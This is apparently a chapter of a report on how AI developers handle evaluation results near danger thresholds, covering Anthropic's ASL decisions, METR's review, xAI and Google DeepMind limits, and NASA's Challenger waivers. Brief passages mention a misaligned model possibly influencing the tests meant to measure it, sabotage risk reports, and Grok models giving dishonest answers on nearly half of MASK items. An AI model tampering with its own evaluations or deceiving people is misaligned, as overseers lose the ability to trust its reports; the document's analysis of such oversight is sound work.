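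The repaired assistant must also take all four tests. Under the regulations in the Barr case, reprocessed drugs must meet every relevant standard before sale, and AI systems need this rule at least as much. The easiest way to reduce harmful answers is to make the assistant refuse more often, which could push refusals of harmless requests from 3.1% to over 5%. Zhu and Zhang had a related experience with their judge, whose first version gave different readings depending on whether the letter A or B stood for "correct". They fixed this by asking each question both ways, but the second version failed because its rankings changed when repeated. The third version failed the next-day test.

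Repeating all four tests puts good results at risk, as staff may point out. If the repair leaves the true rate for injected instructions at 0.8%, the assistant still has about a 21% chance of exceeding the 1% limit in a new test with 500 attempts. With 5,000 attempts, that chance would fall to about 5%. Keeping the old pass would avoid the risk, but nobody would know whether the repair had made the assistant easier to attack.

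## Acting when an AI model is close to a danger threshold

A developer whose model scores close to a danger threshold often has to choose safeguards before a larger test is possible. The developer can treat the model as dangerous, argue that it is still on the safe side of the threshold, or withhold it. The large AI developers have published several such decisions since 2025. Anthropic's are the most detailed, and the company was more cautious about some close results than about others.

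### Claude Opus 4 and an uplift of 2.53

In 2025 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 adds protection against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic requires it once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, needed only ASL-2.

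The uplift trial in Section 2 was one of the tests for this ability. Anthropic reports that participants with only the internet scored 25% ± 13% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. The uplift was 2.53, below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. Anthropic nevertheless called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70, and Anthropic kept that model at ASL-2.

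The ± could be the standard deviation of the participants' scores, half of a 95% interval around the average, or the standard error of the average. An approximate 95% interval for the uplift is

R × exp(±1.96·√((s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²))

where R is the uplift, m₁ and m₀ are the average scores with and without the model, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard errors of those averages. If 13% is a standard deviation and each group had eight people, the standard error is 13/√8, or 4.6 points. If 13% is half of a 95% interval, the standard error is 13/1.96, or 6.6 points.

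| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval for the uplift | Chance that the true uplift is above 2.8 | Chance that it is above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, eight people per group | 1.7 to 3.7 | 30% | under 0.1% |
| Half of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 1% |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% | 11% |

(The chances ignore all other evidence about the model, and with groups this small they are rough.)

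The threshold of 2.8 lies inside all three intervals, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not rule out the danger. By the rule in Section 3, a 30% chance of danger justifies the safeguards if omitting them from a dangerous model would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as adding them to a harmless one. Few people would set the ratio below that for a biological weapon.

By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4's result is less clear than its verdict suggests. If the ± is half of a 95% interval, the interval around its uplift of 1.70 runs from about 0.95 to 3.0 and also contains 2.8. Anthropic had other reasons to treat Sonnet 4 as safer, since outside experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic therefore used judgement, not a formula, to decide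 which result was "close".

The other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. On the long virology tasks from Section 2, where a score above 80% rules the dangerous skill in, the model scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other. The outside experts reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. But the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 knowledge questions, well short of the threshold of 27, and every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the danger threshold, and described the stricter safeguards as "precautionary" and provisional.

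### Claude Opus 4.5, just under one threshold and just over another

By November 2025 Anthropic was routinely applying ASL-3 to its strongest models, and it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5 needed ASL-4. One threshold for ASL-4, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program. Another, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely.

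For the first threshold, PhD-level experts wrote a difficult virology protocol with or without the model. Anthropic had preregistered two warning signs, either of which would count as an important signal. For the second, it used automated tests of programming and research skills. Several results were close:

| Measure | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the expert trial | above 2 | 1.97 |
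| Critical failures per protocol, out of 18 | below 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Score on a suite of AI research tasks | above 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Hard programming problems solved, out of 45 | more than half | 21 |

Anthropic concluded that the model had crossed neither ASL-4 threshold and released it under ASL-3.

The experts with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, so an uplift of 1.97 means that the comparison group scored about 0.339. If the average with the model had been about 0.01 higher, the uplift would have reached the threshold of 2. Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, gives different figures for Opus 4.5: an average score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures (Anthropic, February 2026). The difference between the two averages is nearly six times the 0.01 gap. The later score was lower, but an equal change in the other direction would have pushed the uplift past the threshold.

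In May, Anthropic treated an uplift at 90% of the threshold as close enough for stricter safeguards, but in November it did not treat one at 98.5% that way. The thresholds' different purposes partly explain this. In May, Anthropic regarded an uplift under 2.8 as an acceptable risk, while in November it treated an uplift over 2 only as a sign that capabilities were increasing. Anthropic also considered the November thresholds highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless and the experts averaged 5.8.

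These arguments would also have applied in May, when every participant made critical errors. The availability of safeguards may have mattered more. Anthropic had ASL-3 protections ready to switch on for Opus 4, but its work on the ASL-4 threat model was still preliminary when it released Opus 4.5. It admitted that the case for ruling out CBRN-4 was less clear than it would have liked, and responded by investing in better threat models and tests. That may have been the only practical response short of holding the model back, but it did not change the safeguards.

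### A staff survey as the deciding evidence

Anthropic had decided in advance that a score below 0.6 on AI research tasks would rule out AI R&D-4, while a higher score "would require closer scrutiny". The model scored 0.604, which left open whether it had reached AI R&D-4, so Anthropic needed other evidence.

Some of that evidence came from a survey of 18 employees, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research, then estimated how much more productive it made them and answered whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. Anthropic set a threshold for this survey too. The results would count toward ruling out AI R&D-4 if fewer than half of the participants answered yes and the median estimated productivity boost was below 3x.

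Nobody answered yes, although two people called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate was a 100% improvement, or twice the usual productivity. The mean was 220%, or 3.2 times, so the model would not have met the criterion if Anthropic had written "mean" instead of "median". The median is sensible for a survey like this because a few extreme guesses can shift the mean a lot, but the criterion has to specify which to use before the answers arrive.

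A survey can cover parts of a researcher's job that a short automated test leaves out, such as choosing what to work on, keeping a project going for weeks and coordinating with colleagues. The participants could report where the model failed at these. They noticed, for instance, that it did well on clearly specified tasks but lacked a broader grasp of goals.

Eighteen similar opinions are weaker evidence than 18 independent measurements. The participants were not a random sample of the staff. If they had been, a result of 0 out of 18 would suggest that at most about 15% of all staff would answer yes, but the share of employees who believe something isn't the probability that it is true. Colleagues who use the same model with the same tools can all underestimate what it could do with better tools, and these participants also work for the company that wants to release the model.

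### Claude Opus 4.6 and the answers that changed

Three months later, the automated tests were little help. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the thresholds on most of the AI research tests. One test measured how much the model could speed up a piece of code, and a 300-fold improvement represented about 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved 190-fold with Anthropic's standard software setup and 427-fold with an experimental one, so whether it passed the 300-fold mark depended on the setup. Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" where clean rule-out was difficult.

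Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, staff had used Claude extensively to debug the evaluation software and analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, but considered the danger small for this model. Even unintentional mistakes by Claude in this work matter more near a threshold, where a small error can reverse a verdict.

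In biology, Opus 4.6 crossed the rule-out thresholds on all six short computational tasks, while Opus 4.5 had crossed three. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on one set of virology tasks with an ASL-3 rule-in threshold of 0.8. Anthropic counted this as "at" the threshold, which made no practical difference because the model was getting ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

For ASL-4, Anthropic relied on trials with people. In one, 20 molecular biologists designed new laboratory workflows, either with or without the model. Anthropic had preregistered that concern would require both a significant difference between the two groups and full success by at least some participants. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed. Requiring both results made this alarm harder to trigger, for the reasons in Section 5. In the expert virology trial, protocols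 averaged 6.6 critical failures. Anthropic had by then replaced the 4.5 limit with one of 1.8 (Section 9 covers such changes), but 6.6 was on the safe side of both.

Anthropic based its AI R&D-4 verdict mainly on a new survey of 16 employees, this time including people from general research and maintenance roles as well as heavy users. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding software, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

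Some of the five who gave a worrying answer had also given answers that seemed to contradict it, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The official result was 0 out of 16.

Anthropic had set no rule-out line for this survey, only a general expectation that a model at the threshold would get many affirmative answers. The result would have passed the line for Opus 4.5 even without the follow-up, because 5 of 16 is less than half and the median productivity boost was again 100%. But it would have been a near-threshold pass, since a 95% interval around 5 of 16 runs from about 14% to 56%, which includes half. Reporting 5 of 16 and explaining why several answers were doubtful would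 have given readers more information than reporting 0 of 16.

### METR's review

Anthropic used this survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

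METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", because one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question. The correct count after follow-up was fifteen answers below the threshold and one person who gave no direct answer.

A more serious problem was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An employee who thought the chance was 30% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 1%. The survey could therefore show that most of these employees thought replacement less likely than not, but it could not support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

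Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought both could nudge people toward lower answers. It had the same concern about Anthropic contacting only those whose answers implied more risk. METR rated this last issue minor and had no reason to believe Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

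Section 7 described a similar mistake, in which graders recheck only the answers they had marked as harmful. If some employees misread the question and answered too high, others may have misread it and answered too low. Anthropic could have found both kinds of error by contacting all 16 employees, or a random sample of them.

Based on its controlled trials, METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. This suggests that the productivity estimates are a poor measure, whether they are high or low. It doesn't suggest that Anthropic's verdict was too lenient, because this error would make a model look more useful than it is.

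METR's last main objection is to the threshold itself, because a model can be well short of AI R&D-4 and still be dangerous. AI systems could run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. No researcher would have been fully replaced, but progress might accelerate enough to cause the harms the threshold is meant to prevent.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of outside evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and in the months since the release there had been no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. This supports the view that the model was safe, but it is a weak defence of the decision to release it, because Anthropic could not have known in February what months of public use would show. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR reports that it was published without redactions.)

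### Acting as if the model had crossed

Anthropic had prepared for doubt about whether a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. For a model at that threshold, its policy required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the developer had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such a case for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model reached the threshold. Anthropic said this spared it from making difficult calls about borderline models.

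Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, as it had promised. METR (2026) reviewed the report separately and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis, but was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

OpenAI has taken similar precautions. In July 2025, it applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold for a High rating. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

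The highest level in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". Suppose a developer cannot rule out that an unreleased model has reached that level in cybersecurity, and needs three more weeks of testing to find out. If the developer treated the model as Critical, it would pause any internal work that doesn't meet stronger controls until the tests are done.

If the suspicion is correct, the pause will have kept staff from using a Critical model under weaker controls for three weeks, and if not, the developer will have lost that time on some of its internal work.

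To get an earlier warning, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each dangerous capability below the level at which it expects serious harm. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, it disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level but that a revised version might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

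An alert threshold defines in advance what "close" means, which Anthropic had not done for its uplift of 2.53. It also gives a developer time to build safeguards it doesn't yet have, and Anthropic seems to have lacked safeguards for ASL-4. But an alert doesn't stop a release, and it works only if the gap between the alert and danger thresholds is larger than the progress from one model to the next. Otherwise, a model could cross both at once.

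### When a new model is no worse than the last

By July 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped trying to settle whether a model had crossed the lower biological threshold, which it now called CB-1 and defined in closely similar terms to the earlier ASL-3 threshold. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. Because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had already treated as having the capability, Anthropic gave it the same protections, including automatic filters, limits on who can get exemptions from the filters, and security against theft.

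Anthropic adds that once the right safeguards are in place, it matters less exactly where a model stands, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. This is reasonable for the release decision, but with less detail, outside readers can no longer tell whether a model barely reached the threshold or passed it long ago. That information would help other developers and anyone trying to judge how soon the next threshold will matter.

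The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic ruled this out for Opus 5 by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5, an earlier and very capable model that Anthropic had judged to be below CB-2. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. Anthropic had used the same approach in May for Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model did not go beyond what Anthropic's most capable model could already do (Anthropic).

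Such comparisons save a great deal of work because they let Anthropic skip slow, expensive studies, such as uplift trials, for a model that doesn't advance beyond its existing models. But the verdict on Opus 5 depends on the verdict on Mythos 5, so if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it is probably wrong about Opus 5 too, and each further comparison can repeat the error. The automated test results also conflicted with the other evidence about which model was stronger, so the judgement that Opus 5 is "no more dangerous than Mythos 5" is itself near-threshold. Running a new trial every few models, and judging the results against the absolute threshold, would limit the damage from one wrong verdict.

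### The same result under different thresholds

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, publishes simple numerical limits. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

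According to xAI's model cards, Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%, and Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, had a rate of 49% in its reasoning mode. Both met the limit. If the test had 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 49% would run from about 46% to 52%, so Grok 4.1 passed narrowly. A clear numerical limit makes the verdict easy to check, but this one is so loose that a model can meet it while lying in almost half of the test cases.

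Whether a model passes can depend on where the limit is set, as another developer's results show. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it reported that the model in its standard mode gave harmless responses to 97.92% ± 0.40% of clearly harmful requests, so about 2.1% of its responses were harmful. That narrowly misses the invented company's limit of 2% but would easily meet a limit of 5%. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before it answers, the harmful share fell to about 1.1%, which would meet both limits.

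The three sets of requests differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the companies, but they illustrate why "below our threshold" means little on its own. Someone comparing two developers needs to know each one's measure, score and threshold, and what happens at the threshold. Anthropic's 0.6 led to closer scrutiny, Google DeepMind's alert threshold leads to preparation, and xAI's 1 in 20 is a condition for release.

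### Too much caution or too much judgement

Anthropic arguably read too much into a weak test when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards. The trial was so small that, under the widest of the three intervals, it doesn't show that the model helped. Participants wrote plans on paper, and Anthropic itself considers such trials much weaker than real-world evidence because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Safeguards that filter out dangerous biology can also block legitimate researchers.

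But if the trial was too small to show that Opus 4 was dangerous, it was also too small to show that the model was safe, and Anthropic still had to choose a level of protection. If the ± is a standard deviation and the averages stayed the same, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people per group to bring the top of the interval below 2.8. It could also relax the safeguards later if better evidence arrived, while nobody could undo an attack. The objection is stronger against keeping precautionary safeguards indefinitely without running the better test.

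The opposite criticism is that Anthropic replaced its thresholds with judgement once models began to cross them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic was correct to release that model under ASL-3, but that its process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Anthropic's successive decisions give him some support, because each left outsiders with less to check. Anthropic turned to a survey after Opus 4.5 passed the 0.6 line, relied on a survey with no preset line for Opus 4.6, and relied heavily on comparisons with another model for Opus 5.

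Anthropic can reply that crossing a rule-out threshold was never proof that a model was dangerous. The automated tests covered tasks that take hours, while a researcher's job takes months, so a model could pass every test and still be unable to do the job. METR's evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 was such a model. Anthropic also published the scores that made its decisions look doubtful, including the 1.97 and the 0.604, and METR and others could not have made these criticisms without them.

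This justifies using judgement, but not using it without any rule. Anthropic set no pass threshold for the Opus 4.6 survey, so no set of answers would have obliged it to reach a different verdict. It could have fixed in advance the number of participants, the wording of the options, the share of worrying answers that would change the outcome, and a rule for following up on answers in both directions. Its earlier survey for Opus 4.5 already had some of this.

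Outside reviewers can also catch errors that staff miss, as METR did with the missing answer, but its review appeared three months after the release of Opus 4.6, too late to affect the release decision. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not used it.

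## Granting exceptions and changing thresholds

A company that wants to release a system despite a missed criterion can grant an exception or change the criterion. If the invented company waives its 2% limit for the assistant at 2.3%, the limit stays in force, and the next assistant at 2.3% will also fail. If it raises the limit to 2.5%, every later assistant at 2.3% will pass without a signed exception. Engineers have strict procedures for exceptions, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how such a procedure can fail.

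### How NASA grants a waiver

At NASA, people must comply with every requirement unless the agency formally grants relief, usually as a waiver. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) describes such requests as an expected and accepted part of setting proper requirements. It lists ten things that a request must contain. The table groups them into eight and adds what the invented company might write:

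| What NASA asks for | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| The requirement and the proposed departure from it | At most 2% of harmful requests answered; release at a measured 2.3% |
| Why complying is impossible or undesirable | The assistant now on sale has a security flaw that the company cannot repair |
| The change in risk to the public, staff, property, crew and mission | 3,000 more harmful answers per million harmful requests than at the limit, or 14,000 more if the true rate is at the top of the interval |
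| Confirmation that no law or higher-level policy forbids it | None does, and the assistant met the separate criterion for grave requests |
| Whether and when the system will comply | In the next version, due in 60 days |
| Other ways of managing the risk | A filter for the kinds of request behind most of the 23 answers |
| The safety authority's view of the technical case | A signed opinion from someone outside the product team |
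| Agreement from the people who would take the risk | Not obtainable |

NASA requires formal agreement from the people at risk, or their representatives, whenever human safety is involved. An astronaut can agree, but the company can't ask everyone a fraudster might target. The company should therefore grant waivers more reluctantly than NASA does.

The head of safety at NASA headquarters approves waivers or delegates that power to a safety official assigned to the project, but does not delegate decisions in some areas, including nuclear safety and the rules for spacecraft that carry people. This role is separate from project management because, as NASA's *Technical Authority Process* puts it, "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". NASA's *Waiver FAQs* adds that one person must be responsible, because if nobody can identify that person, no one is really responsible.

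A 2010 NASA standard requires two signatures for a waiver. A safety official confirms that the requester has quantified the risk and that the right experts have commented. A manager senior to the requester then accepts the risk. If someone files a dissenting opinion, the local official can no longer decide, and the request goes to headquarters. Urgent work can get a faster waiver, but only for a specific period, and the usual officials must review it as soon as possible.

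The standard's form also has a field for how long the waiver will last, with "until launch" as one possible answer. According to NASA's software handbook, one edition of the agency's rules on directives allowed waivers only for a specific period. Without an expiry date, an exception can continue because nobody reviews it. The safety office at headquarters must get a copy of each decided request within ten days. That copy is an internal record, but an AI developer should publish its waivers, since much of the risk falls on outsiders who have no other way to learn of it.

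### The launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters

Each joint between the segments of the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters had a primary rubber O-ring to hold in the hot gas and a secondary one as backup. On January 28, 1986, gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the history of exceptions for these seals.

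In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the secondary O-ring between booster segments as a reliable backup, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, days before the next launch. Two NASA managers indicated in interviews that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this. He recalled that people in the programme considered the boosters one of its least worrisome parts.

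After a flight in February 1984, engineers found that hot gas had eroded two primary rings. Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that such erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage still held the pressure. NASA accepted the risk of further erosion on this basis. The margin was 0.005 inches, and it depended on Thiokol's calculation being correct.

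The calculation failed in 1985, when engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring held but was also damaged. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, responded by imposing a launch constraint. By Marshall's written definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

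Mulloy then waived the constraint for all seven later flights, including Challenger's last. A nozzle joint again showed erosion or other signs of hot gas on five of the six flights before Challenger's last, so the record did not support concluding that the problem would not recur. Mulloy told the Commission that he understood a constraint differently, as a requirement to present the latest data before each flight and show that the damage was within "our experience base". This is a much looser criterion, because every new case of damage adds to the experience.

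The compensating measure was also flawed. Mulloy relied on a leak check at a higher air pressure, 200 pounds per square inch, to prove that the primary ring could seal, but the air also blew holes in the putty that shielded the ring from hot gas. Nozzle joints had shown damage on 12% of flights when the check used 50 pounds, 56% after it was raised to 100, and 88% after it was raised to 200. Other things may have changed between those flights, but Mulloy agreed that the check was one cause of the holes and that the holes were the main cause of erosion.

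NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but managers at that level and at headquarters apparently did not know of this one. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Jesse Moore, who headed the final flight readiness review, was unaware that Mulloy had imposed and waived it. Headquarters did know about the erosion. An August 1985 briefing had recommended faster work on a repair and concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

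The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, while Challenger's leak was in a joint between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that engineers had used the same kind of analysis for both joints, so they should have doubted it for the segment joints once it failed for the nozzle joint. Mulloy replied that he hadn't really thought about why he had set no constraint on the segment joints. When one result discredits a method, an evaluator should recheck every other pass that relied on it.

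Challenger's launch did not meet even Mulloy's looser criterion. The joint temperature was 31°F, and the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F. In a bench test at 50°F, an O-ring had failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes. The evening before the launch, NASA and Thiokol held a teleconference about the cold, and according to the Commission, no one thought to invite a safety representative.

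### How exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded that judgement through the official procedure. Similar damage on the next flight was then no longer surprising, and slightly worse damage seemed like a small change. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She argued that the managers had not knowingly broken rules to protect the schedule.

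The record up to early 1985 fits her account well. After the coldest flight, in January 1985, Thiokol told NASA that the next flight might show the same damage and that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". The engineers were comparing each result with the last one they had accepted, which is the same mistake Section 1 described with the 2% limit.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan's explanation substitutes culture for power. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against it, and their managers overruled them. On July 31, 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had written to his vice president that the earlier position on the joint had been "mistakenly accepted". He warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a joint between segments failed in the same way as the nozzle joint. This supports Perrow's criticism, because Boisjoly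 did not see the damage as normal but had no authority to stop a flight.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Putting an expiry date on an exception helps against drift, because someone has to justify the exception again against the original limit. It does little when managers can overrule an engineer who already sees the danger. NASA's 2010 rule on dissent helps more in that case, because it takes the decision away from the local official.

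The hypothetical company could also limit how often it renews a waiver. If it releases three assistants in a row at about 2.3%, each with a waiver, its real limit is no longer 2%. It should then either improve the assistant or argue openly for a higher limit.

### When a threshold should change

Some thresholds should change. A test may be broken, for example because some of its "harmful" requests are harmless. It may be saturated, like the Anthropic biology test in Section 2, which even an older model had passed. Researchers may also learn more about the threat. If they found that one good script is enough to defraud thousands of people, a limit on the share of requests answered would measure the wrong thing.

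NASA's 2010 standard lets a project rewrite a safety requirement with local approval if the new version fully meets the original intent and adds no risk. Any other rewrite needs a waiver. An AI developer could divide changes the same way. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one would be routine, but raising a limit on harm would need senior approval.

A company that merely dislikes a result can cite the same reasons for a change as one with a broken test. One useful check is whether the company would have made the change if the result had fallen on the other side of the threshold. Suppose staff search the 1,000 requests after the near miss and decide that 30 were harmless, including 5 that the assistant answered. The count becomes 18 out of 970, or 1.9%, and the assistant passes. If the company audits every test set on a fixed date, it would have found those 30 requests after a pass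 too, but if staff searched only because the assistant had answered 23 requests, it probably wouldn't have.

People tend to answer this question in their own favor. The company can make the check stricter by giving the proposed change to reviewers who don't know the score. The reviewers should also look for errors in both directions, as graders should (Section 7).

A company that loosens a threshold, even for good reason, should apply the change only from the next test and publish the verdict under both thresholds. If everyone agrees that the old limit was wrong, the company can use a waiver in the meantime, which requires a signature and a published reason. If the test itself was at fault, the company can invalidate the result and run the test again (Section 7).

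But if the company tightens its threshold after new evidence shows that 2% is too dangerous, it shouldn't release the current assistant at 1.9% just because the new limit formally starts with the next one.

Fafuła (2026) published both verdicts in this way in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. He used up-or-down bets on shares to test whether removing a language model's tendency to refuse requests also changes its other decisions. One of his predictions was that the original models would express low confidence more often than the altered ones, with low confidence defined in advance as 0.45 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. At most 0.2% of any model's answers were that low, so the cut-off could reveal almost nothing, and he reported the prediction as not confirmed.

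He then tried a cut-off of 0.60, which he labelled exploratory because he had chosen it after seeing the data. In one of the two model families, the share of low-confidence answers rose from 16% to 30% after the alteration, the opposite of what he had predicted. Readers can see both results and decide how much to trust the second. This is a single-author draft with no product at stake, so he had less to lose by reporting an unwelcome result than a developer would before a launch. To test the effect properly, he can set the 0.60 cut-off in advance for a new study.

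Anthropic lowered the threshold for one biology warning sign from 4.5 critical failures per protocol to 1.8 (Section 8), and this change is harder to judge. It did not affect the verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. But a later model that averaged 3 failures would trigger the old warning and not the new one, so readers would then need to know why Anthropic had changed the threshold.

### When AI developers rewrite their policies

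A developer's safety policy contains thresholds and promises about what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Weakening a promise can allow a release as effectively as moving a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of twelve companies and found that xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their policies during the study, had both weakened some commitments without clear justification.

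One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The new version refers only to "historical rates", so it is unclear how close a model is to the threshold. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August its policy said only that it "may notify" them. xAI had also dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards.

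As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company can simplify its public policy while keeping or improving its internal practice, and some changes may reflect what it has learned. Outsiders can't tell whether this is the case without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. Legal risk may also influence the wording. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will" in that document.

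In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its capability thresholds to safeguards. Version 3 removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. In an updated edition of their review, Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes elsewhere, because Anthropic published extensive reasoning.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were more critical of Anthropic's change. One wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors. The index also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pause pledges, and it recommends that Anthropic reverse its change.

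Developers' main reason for granting exceptions or changing thresholds is competition. If a careful developer pauses and its rivals don't, the public may use the rivals' less protected models. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards in that situation, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small. The company would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

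This reasoning is sound only if the rival's model offers the same dangerous help to the same people. It can also excuse every developer at once. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If two companies had such a policy and both their models enabled the same attack, neither model would enable it uniquely, so neither company would have to act. A company that relies on a competitor clause should therefore treat it as a waiver, name the rival model, publish the evidence that the model is equally dangerous, and set an expiry date.

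Some defenders of flexibility also argue that overly rigid commitments distort risk assessment. If crossing a threshold means halting development, staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it. The temptation is real, and Section 8 described several close calls that Anthropic resolved by judgement. But without the commitment, a company can find that a model is dangerous and still keep developing it. Having outsiders make the assessment would reduce the temptation while keeping the requirement to halt.

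A joint pause would address the worry about competition. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option in 2026 of slowing or pausing, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither company committed to going first or defined what would trigger the pause.

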